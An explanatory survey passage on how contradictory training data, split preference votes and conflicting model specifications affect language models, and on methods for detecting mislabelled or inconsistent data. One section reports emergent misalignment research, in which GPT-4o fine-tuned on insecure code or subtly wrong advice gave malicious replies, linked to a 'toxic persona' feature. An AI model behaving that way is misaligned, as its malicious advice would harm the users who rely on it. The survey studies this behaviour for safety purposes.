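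Bahri and Jiang suggest that noisy labels may cause churn by giving the network conflicting information. They illustrate this with a simulated dataset in which 10% of the labels are wrong, but their experiments on churn don't vary the amount of noise. In their tests on house numbers, a method designed to resist label noise reduced churn from 14.6% to 12.0%. A general penalty on large outputs reduced it slightly more, to 11.9%, so we can't conclude from this result that wrong labels caused the churn.

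Researchers could test this directly by training many networks on copies of a dataset with different shares of wrong labels. At each share, all runs would use the same wrong labels and differ only in their seed. The researchers would also need networks trained on fewer examples, all correctly labelled, that were as accurate as the networks trained on wrong labels. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether churn rose because the labels contradicted each other or because the networks made more mistakes.

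The Pythia runs can't settle the question for language models. All 50 were trained on the same text, including whatever contradictions it contains, with no matching runs on text without them.

### Disagreement between models and inconsistency within one

Two retrained models can disagree completely on a question while each answers it consistently. Suppose one gives answer A a probability of 99.9% and the other gives answer B the same probability. If asked the question many times, each would almost always give its own answer again, even at temperature 1.

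Two models can also agree with each other while each gives inconsistent answers. If both give A a probability of 55%, both answer A at temperature zero, but at temperature 1, two replies from the same model would disagree about half the time. Neither example depends on which answer is right, so accuracy doesn't measure either kind of disagreement.

A measure's name can make it unclear whether it tracks stability during training or consistency afterwards. Van der Wal and colleagues use "self-consistency" for the agreement between a model's final checkpoint and its earlier ones. This agreement increased late in training as the models settled on their answers, but it doesn't show whether a finished model would answer a reworded question the same way.

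People who use a single model don't normally see how retrained versions of it would have answered. They may notice the disagreement when a developer replaces the model, because the new version may reject a loan application that the old one would have approved.

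## What happens when an assistant is trained on conflicting instructions and preferences?

When judges disagree about which of two responses is better, training can make an assistant favour the majority's choice much more strongly than the judges did. Its replies then become more consistent but reflect the minority's preference less often. Contradictory example answers and contradictory written rules could make an assistant less predictable, but the studies so far don't isolate their effects.

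### Where the contradictions enter

Developers usually take a model trained on raw text and fine-tune it on prompts paired with responses to imitate. This stage still uses cross-entropy loss, so two incompatible answers to one prompt affect the model as they would in any other text.

Preference data usually come next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. Developers then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. The preference data contain contradictions when two judges disagree about the same responses, or when one judge rates them differently on different days.

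A model specification affects the weights less directly. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that "be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict whenever a helpful answer would be dangerous, so the model has to learn during training how to weigh them. If whoever applies the principles favours helpfulness in one case and harmlessness in a nearly identical one, the training examples will contradict each other.

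### Example answers that a model fails to learn

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models could recognise the answers they had trained on. They turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked it several times. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples remained unlearned, meaning the model picked the recorded answer less than 20% of the time. The researchers propose five causes, of which contradictory data is only one; others include missing background knowledge and too little training.

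To deal with contradictions, they searched a mixture of question-answering datasets for pairs of examples with similar meanings and had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. They deleted the answers it judged wrong. If it judged both answers in a pair correct, they kept both but put them in different training batches. The table shows accuracy with each step alone and with both.

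| Model | Untreated data | Deletion only | Separate batches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 84.5% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 81.8% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 83.6% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 86.5% |

Xue and colleagues take the improvement from separate batches as evidence that conflict was the main reason the models hadn't learned these examples, but the results don't establish this. Deleting wrong answers should help whether or not they contradict anything. The published algorithm also separates any two similar examples that are both correct, without checking that their answers conflict. Keeping similar examples apart makes each batch more varied, which might help by itself. Separating random pairs, or similar pairs whose answers agree, would have been a useful control.

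It is unclear why putting conflicting examples in separate batches would resolve a real contradiction. Suppose one prompt has two recorded answers, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If both examples are in the same batch, their updates to the weights cancel out. If they are in separate batches, the model moves towards one answer and then back towards the other. The best fit is an even split in both cases.

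### Mixtures of correct and incorrect advice

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes gave malicious replies to prompts unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how much bad data is needed to cause it.

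Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. They then gave it 44 test prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and measured how often its answers showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong in health advice, but it took 75% in code. About ten of the test prompts concerned health, which may explain part of the difference.

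The examples in these mixtures conflict in what they imply about the assistant, since some show it giving sound advice and others show it giving bad advice, even if no question appears with two different answers. A model that only matched frequencies would give bad advice on about a quarter of health questions and behave normally elsewhere.

To find out what else had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that such a persona lowers the loss by making the incorrect training answers more probable, but also causes other bad behaviour.

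The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. A minority of conflicting examples can therefore change a model internally before a test of its behaviour detects anything.

The order of the examples also seems to matter. The 1,500 secure examples in a set with 75% insecure code didn't prevent misalignment. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on secure code after it had trained on 6,000 insecure examples, about 120 secure examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. In the mixture, the insecure examples kept pushing the weights towards misalignment, but the later training contained none.

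*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a lower threshold for harm. GPT-4o's performance and safety dropped sharply when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, and it became highly unreliable when less than half was correct. Part of this decline is technical, and a model can make more technical errors without becoming malicious.

Mixing good data on other subjects with the bad examples may not help much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated chat data did not eliminate emergent misalignment. But many models seem less susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

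### What a reward model learns from a split vote

Suppose 100 judges compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 60 prefer A. A reward model gives each response a score, and the usual formula converts the gap d between the scores into a predicted probability that a judge prefers A:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

As with two answers in a text, the loss is lowest when p matches the frequency, 0.6. The gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all 100 judges had preferred A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

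Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single winner before training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out that common methods then treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Training can then widen the gap beyond 0.41.

Even a reward model with the right gap can produce a one-sided assistant, because always giving A still earns the highest average reward. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies the original odds of A over B by

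e^(0.41/β).

The table gives the result for an assistant that originally gave A and B equally often.

| Penalty strength β | Replies that give A | Chance that two replies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 3% |

A weak penalty therefore exaggerates the judges' 60/40 split, just as a low temperature exaggerates the differences between a model's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same solution. The calculation assumes that the model can adjust its probabilities for this pair freely. In practice, the same weights also determine its probabilities for many other prompts, so the result will be less exact.

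With β at 0.1, the assistant is much more consistent than the people who trained it, but it almost never gives the response that 40% of them would have preferred.

Errors in the reward model can also easily reverse a small gap. Suppose they shift the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model would then score B higher about 21% of the time, and training would push the assistant towards B. Two versions of an assistant could therefore give opposite answers to a disputed question. If the judges had been split 90 to 10, the gap would be 2.2 and a reversal would be very unlikely.

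### Giving disputed votes less weight

Huang and colleagues propose a method for handling disagreement between judges. It estimates how reliable each judge is and uses these estimates to infer which of two responses is better. It drops pairs that look like ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable judges disagree.

They applied it to three standard training methods, using the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 improved and four fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The scores measure how often a judge preferred the model's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model, so they don't show whether its answers became more consistent.

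Most of the gain seems to have come from changing or dropping labels. Llama-3-8B trained with ordinary DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.6% on one benchmark. Changing only the weights raised this to 35.8%, changing only the labels to 37.5%, and changing both to 38.3%.

The weighting is fairly mild. If all the judges are equally reliable, a 3-to-2 vote has a weight of about 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88. The pair still has one recorded winner, so a lower weight doesn't restore the 60/40 split. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, only more slowly. Training on all five votes separately would put the lowest loss at a gap of 0.41.

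### Judges who contradict themselves

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many votes don't reflect a settled preference. They compared the scores one person gave to very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. The inconsistency rate was 19.9% in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, and 35.7% in PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are.

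The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. Some differences were extreme. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

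In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 57% of these to the absence of any real preference, as when one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attribute another 32% to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another.

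A reward model that minimises squared error would learn the average of the three scores for the greeting, about 53. Random errors like these should partly cancel out over many ratings, but systematic ones won't. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the judges rated harm 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

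This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. A person who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so excluding inconsistent judges may favour those who give high ratings to everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

### How noisy are common preference datasets?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in five public datasets.

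| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, is the share of samples that a program called Cleanlab flagged. Cleanlab compares each recorded label with a model's predictions and flags the label if the model gave it a low probability. A flag can therefore mean that the judge made a mistake, that the model's prediction was wrong, or that the preference was a matter of taste.

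The way the researchers divided the data may also have inflated the 39% figure. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so they probably treated each response as a separate sample labelled "chosen" or "rejected". But a good response can lose to a better one, and a model that sees only the losing response may disagree with the label "rejected" even though the judge made no mistake. SHP also consists of comparisons, while the three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the judges were wrong.

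Pan and colleagues also tested how noisy labels affect a finished assistant. They flipped some labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, trained reward models on the result and used these to train assistants. Their reward model leaves out examples whose labels fit poorly with its predictions for similar responses. Compared with an ordinary reward model, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on three safety tests from 73% to 75%, 22% to 27% and 66% to 68%. Llama-2-7B gained about one to four points.

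Better handling of noise in the reward model can therefore make an assistant somewhat safer. The comparison doesn't show how much harm the noise did, because it doesn't include an assistant trained on the original labels.

### When the written rules conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in specifications by studying how models behave. They started with a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. One request was for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs.

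The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored how far each reply favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. In more than 70,000 cases, the replies differed substantially across most of the models.

The researchers then checked replies from five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. Three models judged each reply by majority vote, and a verdict of "non-compliant" or "ambiguous" counted as a failure. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where their replies differed widely. The rate at which all five failed was 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement and 9.7% in the highest.

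Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different replies all break the specification's rules, perhaps no reply can follow them all. For example, the specification tells models to assume users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or someone planning harm, answering it may break the safety rule, and refusing may break the rule about intentions.

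The failures seem to have a common cause. At least one of the five models failed on 82.1% of the requests with wide disagreement, and all five failed on 5.1%. If the models had failed independently and equally often, each would have failed on about 29% of these requests, and all five would have failed on only 0.2%. However, the common cause could be similar training or a shared tendency of the judges rather than a conflict in the rules.

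The judges often disagreed with one another too. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a reply, the failure rate in the range with the most disagreement would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the reply because it contained no false statements, while another considered the omissions a failure of accuracy.

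Models sometimes behave the same way even when their rules conflict. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the specification's rules on factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it breaks the rules that tell models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

### Five conflicts among 405 rules

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the text of OpenAI's specification directly. Its system, VeriSpec, divided the August 2026 version into 405 rules and grouped related ones. It compared only rules with the same level of authority, because the specification already states which level takes precedence.

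A language model then searched each group for conflicts. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules applied, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the text resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

| Situation | One rule | Conflicting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants comments added to faulty code and only code in return | Leave everything else unchanged | Return code that runs |
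| A local law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it | Obey local law | Tell users about legally required omissions |
| A user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery | State clearly that violations of human rights are wrong | Don't impose an objective viewpoint on creative work |
| A developer wants only the translation of a false sentence, for use by software | Return the result without comment | Point out false premises |
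| A user who has put their child at risk asks to hear that they are not a bad mother | Politeness is allowed, to avoid worsening concerns about self-image | Don't flatter users |

The last conflict is weaker than the others. A rule that allows polite reassurance doesn't require it, so an assistant could obey both rules by not giving any.

When the researchers dropped these requirements, the same model flagged 221 apparent conflicts, of which the reviewers confirmed only three. Exceptions and worked examples elsewhere in the specification resolved most of the others. The five confirmed conflicts are hard to compare with the failure rates that Zhang and colleagues found, because one pair of conflicting rules can affect many requests. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

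Neither study observed the examples and rewards that the models learned from. Zhang and colleagues compared finished models, while Xie and colleagues compared passages of text and point out that outsiders don't know which version of the specification a developer used to train a particular model. Models may also disagree because their training or abilities differ, and a conflict that they all resolve in the same way won't show in their behaviour.

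A conflict in the specification may not carry over into the training signal, because a single grading model might always favour the same rule and so give consistent rewards. If its grades varied as much as the three judges' did, similar replies would earn different rewards, creating the same problem for the assistant as a split vote. To test whether the conflicts affect training, a developer could train two assistants from the same checkpoint, one with the current specification and one with the five conflicts resolved, and then give each the five situations repeatedly.

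## How can contradictions be found in the data and during training?

Software can easily find identical inputs with different labels. Contradictions between differently worded texts are much harder to find, and a person usually has to confirm them. Models tend to learn wrong labels late in training, which can help identify them, but they may also learn correct examples late if those are rare or difficult.

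### From identical inputs to similar ones

A program can find exact duplicates by calculating a hash of each input, a short code that is the same for identical inputs. It then compares the labels of inputs that share a hash. This can find contradictions such as the 43 pairs of identical ImageNet pictures with different labels, but it misses near-duplicates, because changing one pixel or adding a space changes the hash.

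A program can find near-duplicate passages by measuring how many words they share. Suppose one page reads "The height of Mount Bartle Frere is 1,622 metres" and another has the same sentence with 1,611. The two sentences share eight of their ten distinct words. But the first sentence shares only one of 15 distinct words with "Queensland's highest peak rises to 1,611 metres", so a search by words would miss that contradiction. A search by meaning could find it using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

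Similar passages may agree, contradict each other or concern different things, so a person or a language model still has to judge each pair. A million passages form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to judge, so practical systems compare each passage only with the few most similar to it.

### Conflicting facts across Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a system for finding contradictions between any two parts of English Wikipedia. Given a short statement of a single fact, a language model searches for passages that might contradict it and uses the results to plan the next search. The model can also check whether a name shared by two passages refers to the same person, or request an explanation of a technical term. It then scores how likely the fact is to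 be inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia.

The researchers drew 700 facts at random from the November 2024 version of Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and a manual check confirmed contradictions in 23. They estimate that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The estimate is a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. A sampled fact may be right and the statement that contradicts it wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how many facts are false.

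Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, such as 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. These are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3%, since even the mathematics rate, which they describe as markedly low, is higher than that. The figures may instead be each subject's share of the flagged facts. Either way, 23 confirmed cases allow only a rough comparison between subjects.

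Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect benchmarks built on it. AmbigQA is a set of questions that should each have one answer, but Wikipedia contradicts the answer in 4.0% of cases. FEVEROUS tests whether a system can check claims against Wikipedia. Of the claims it labels as supported, 7.3% conflict with another Wikipedia passage. One concerns a French duke's title, which Wikipedia dates to 1515 in one place and 1492 in another. A system that rejected the claim because it found the earlier date would be marked wrong, even though a Wikipedia passage supports its answer.

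The researchers used CLAIRE to collect 331 confirmed contradictions. In 54.7% of them, the two sides gave different numbers, and in 42% of these cases the numbers differed by only one, often in a date. Some contradictions take a calculation to notice. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gave his birth date as February 1902, which would have made him 34.

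CLAIRE isn't reliable enough to work without people. Its AUROC on a test set of such facts was 75.1%, which means it would score a contradicted fact higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was harder than a random sample because a filter had already removed facts for which a simple search found no possible contradiction. CLAIRE's false alarms came from people with the same name, statements about different dates, differences of viewpoint and rounding. In one rounding case, an article converts a five-cent subway fare from 1904 to $2 in 2023 money, and another converts it to $1.70.

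Checking the facts that CLAIRE flags takes a lot of time. It flagged 6.3% of the random sample, so a million facts would produce about 63,000 flags. The people who labelled the test set took 6.5 minutes per fact on average, so checking all the flagged facts would take them about 6,800 hours. Still, eight experienced Wikipedia editors in a study found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools.

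### Signals from repeated passes

Developers usually train classifiers on the same examples many times and can record the model's prediction for each example on every pass. If an example's loss stays high across these passes, its label may be wrong.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts forgetting events, which occur when a model gives the recorded answer for an example on one pass and a different answer on the next. An example with the history right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right has two forgetting events.

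Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability the model gives to the recorded label. They call its mean over all passes confidence and its standard deviation variability. For six passes with probabilities p1 to p6 and mean m, the variability is

√(((p1 − m)² + … + (p6 − m)²) / 6).

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) averages each example's margin over the training passes. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest logit among the other labels. With only two labels, it equals the log-odds of the recorded label, so a probability of 0.8 gives a margin of ln 4, or about 1.4.

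The table shows these signals for three invented pictures in a task with two labels, "gull" and "tern". "Right" means the model's answer matches the recorded label, even if that label is false.

| | Typical gull | Unusual gull | Gull labelled "tern" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.80, right | 0.60, right | 0.20, wrong |
| Pass 2 | 0.90, right | 0.40, wrong | 0.10, wrong |
| Pass 3 | 0.95, right | 0.70, right | 0.10, wrong |
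| Pass 4 | 0.97, right | 0.45, wrong | 0.15, wrong |
| Pass 5 | 0.98, right | 0.80, right | 0.30, wrong |
| Pass 6 | 0.99, right | 0.90, right | 0.55, right |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average loss | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.65 |
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Variability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average margin | 3.1 | 0.7 | −1.4 |

The mislabelled picture has the highest average loss, the lowest confidence and the only negative margin. Its variability is close to the unusual gull's. Like the typical gull, it has no forgetting events, but only because the model didn't fit the wrong label until the last pass and had no chance to forget it.

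Forgetting events are a poor signal in short training runs. *LiLAW* (2025) compared several signals on a photograph collection with half its labels changed at random. Forgetting counts had an AUROC of 0.50 after three passes and 0.58 after ten, while two other signals reached about 0.94 after three. Forgetting events are more informative in longer training. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the most forgotten pictures were mislabelled ones, and every mislabelled picture the network learned was forgotten at least once.

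*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that divides the data into parts, predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts, and compares these predictions with the recorded labels. Suppose pictures labelled "tern" receive an average "tern" probability of 0.8. A picture labelled "gull" then counts as a probable tern if its "tern" probability is at least 0.8. Counting such cases for every pair of labels gives an estimate of how often people recorded one label when the other was true. Cleanlab, the program used for the noise estimate for HH-RLHF, implements this method.

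### Hard examples look like wrong ones

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested their signals on WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which a model fills a blank with one of two options. They flipped 1% of the labels and trained a simple detector to find the flipped ones. The detector made no mistakes on a balanced test when it used confidence alone, but did much worse with variability alone. However, they had flipped only examples that were easy for the model, so its low confidence in the new labels was simple to spot.

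Natural errors were harder to find. The detector flagged only 31 of about 40,000 original examples. When two researchers relabelled a selection without seeing the recorded labels, they judged 67% of the flagged examples wrong or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. If that 13% is typical, the detector missed thousands of doubtful examples, though many may be ambiguous rather than wrong.

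Fluctuating examples can also be useful to a model. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the third of WinoGrande with the highest variability, it scored 87.6% on a separate test, compared with 86.0% after training on the full dataset. Such examples may help a model place the boundary between classes because they tend to lie near it, as *Trust the Unreliability* (2026) found for medical images.

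*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that high entropy, meaning that a model spreads its probability over several labels, can't distinguish a wrong label from a difficult picture. Persistent disagreement between the model's prediction and the recorded label was a better sign of a wrong label. For difficult pictures, the prediction tended to match the label at some points in training and not at others, as it did for the unusual gull.

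A developer also has to decide how low a margin must be to flag an example. A threshold of zero can flag many correct labels. In CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures had a negative average margin when 40% of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues instead move some training pictures to an extra class, where every label is certain to be wrong. They set the threshold at the margin that 99% of these pictures fall below, and flag any other picture at or below it.

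On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels changed, removing the flagged pictures cut the error on new pictures from 43.3% to 12.5%. A network trained on only the correctly labelled pictures had an error of 9.7%. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, removing the 13% of pictures that the method flagged lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. Some of those pictures may have been ambiguous rather than wrongly labelled.

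*ChronoSelect* adds a separate category for difficult examples. It compresses each picture's history of predictions into four running averages, from early to recent. If the loss falls from each average to the next, it treats the label as clean when predictions for two altered versions of the picture also agree, and as difficult but usable when they don't. It treats all other labels as wrong, which could include a correct label if the picture's loss fluctuates enough.

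### Signals that fade

Most of these signals have to be recorded before the model memorises the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the pictures. The loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.98 after two passes through the data, but 0.76 after 40 passes, when the model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels. On nine text tasks, the average AUROC after full training was 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

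One method uses the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change each weight. It compares examples by which weights they would change most, rather than by the size of the gradient, which shrinks as the model fits the label. A gull labelled "tern" produces a pattern of weight changes that fits neither typical gulls nor typical terns. The method flags the example if changing the label to "gull" gives a better match.

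This gave an AUROC of 0.965 on the mislabelled pictures after 40 passes, but an average of only 0.72 on text. Confident learning did about as well on the pictures, at 0.967, but required training four more models. It did much worse when the errors followed a pattern. When Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 to a fixed similar class, its AUROC fell to 0.69, compared with 0.94 for their method. This is probably because a consistent error is a pattern that other models learn too, so the wrong label no longer looks unlikely.

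People and software may also disagree about which labels are doubtful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 didn't match well with those people recognised.

### Two runs may flag different examples

In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) tested whether a model forgets the same examples each time it is trained. They fine-tuned two kinds of image classifier on retinal scans and bird photographs, using the same training pictures with ten random seeds. They then estimated how quickly the classifier forgot each picture.

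The rank correlation of these estimates between two runs of the same classifier was 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Between the two kinds of classifier, it was only 0.30 for the scans and 0.19 for the birds. An example's fragility therefore depends partly on chance and partly on the model. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) also notes that the choice of model is crucial for detecting wrong labels.

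Earlier studies found better agreement. Toneva and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.89 between runs trained from scratch. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and found correlations of at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the low figures. The measure may also matter. In Daga and Ramu's study, more than half of the pictures were never forgotten once learned, so they all score zero, but their probabilities can still differ slightly.

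Averaging several runs gives a more stable ranking. If the disagreement is random and r is the correlation between two single runs, the correlation between two averages of five runs should be

5r / (1 + 4r).

For Toneva and colleagues' value of 0.892, this gives 0.976, which matches their measurement. For values from 0.37 to 0.59, it gives about 0.75 to 0.88, but it requires five times as much training.

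A stable score may still be little help in deciding how often to show each example. Daga and Ramu tried several approaches, including showing easily forgotten pictures more often. None of 48 comparisons showed a clear gain over sampling all pictures equally, although the tests could only detect differences of about four percentage points or more.

### Text that a model sees only once

Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. A single pass gives only one probability for each example, so forgetting events can't occur and the variability is zero. Confident learning would require training several language models. It also assumes a short list of labels, but a sentence can have many correct continuations.

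Developers could instead save checkpoints and test each one on the same text without training on it again. Calculating the loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so testing the whole corpus at ten checkpoints would take more than three times as much computation as the training itself. In practice, they could test only a sample. They would also have to measure the loss on the few tokens that state a fact, because one number barely affects the average loss of a page. A high loss on those tokens could mean that other pages contradict the fact, or just that the fact is rare.

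### What influence estimates offer

Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on a query, such as a question with a particular answer, would change if training had left out one example. Measuring this directly would take a new training run for every example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

influence = g(query) × H⁻¹ × g(example).

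Here g is the gradient of the loss on the query or the example, and H is the curvature of the average training loss. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the query's loss.

A contradicting example has a negative influence on the answer it contradicts, as the earlier case of three examples of answer A and one of answer B shows. Suppose the model can adjust only the log-odds of A. At the best fit, where A has a probability of 0.75, the gradient is −0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and H is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. For a query with answer A, each A example has an influence of 0.33 and the B example has an influence of −1. Dividing these influences by four gives an estimate of how leaving out one example would change the loss on A. Leaving out an A example would raise it by about 0.08, and leaving out the B example would lower it by about 0.25. The exact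 changes are a rise of 0.12 and a fall of 0.29.

For a large language model, H is far too big to calculate exactly. Common methods approximate it in one extra pass over the training data, without using records from earlier passes.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such approximations on small language models similar to GPT-2. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For the facts that only the first model had learned, they checked which sentences the approximations ranked highest. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France. With one approximation, 66% of the top ten sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two.

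Sentences that mention only Paris may still have helped the model, so the other results weren't necessarily useless. But a developer looking for the page behind a false claim would have to read many pages that don't state it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

An example's influence can also change during training. In *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, Xu and Wu (2025) estimated influence separately for different stretches of training and found only a weak correlation between early and late influence. They report detecting corrupted examples with over 98% accuracy from a single pass near the end of training. Their main method stores the weights after every step in the chosen stretch, which would be impractical for a large language model. They also describe a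 version that uses occasional checkpoints.

Chance also affects how many mislabelled examples a method finds. *f-INE* (2025) used four influence methods to find mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10 and reports that the share found had a variance of 0.01 to 0.03 over three training runs. A variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, although three runs are too few to measure it well.

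### What to do with a confirmed contradiction

A developer can correct a contradiction, date the conflicting statements, keep both with their sources, or drop one or both.

Correction is best for a plain error that a reliable source can settle, such as Costa's age. It keeps the rest of the page and leaves one answer instead of two. But somebody has to look up each case, and automatic corrections are often wrong. When Li and colleagues' method proposed a label for a mislabelled picture, the label was correct in 39% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and model, with a median of 73%.

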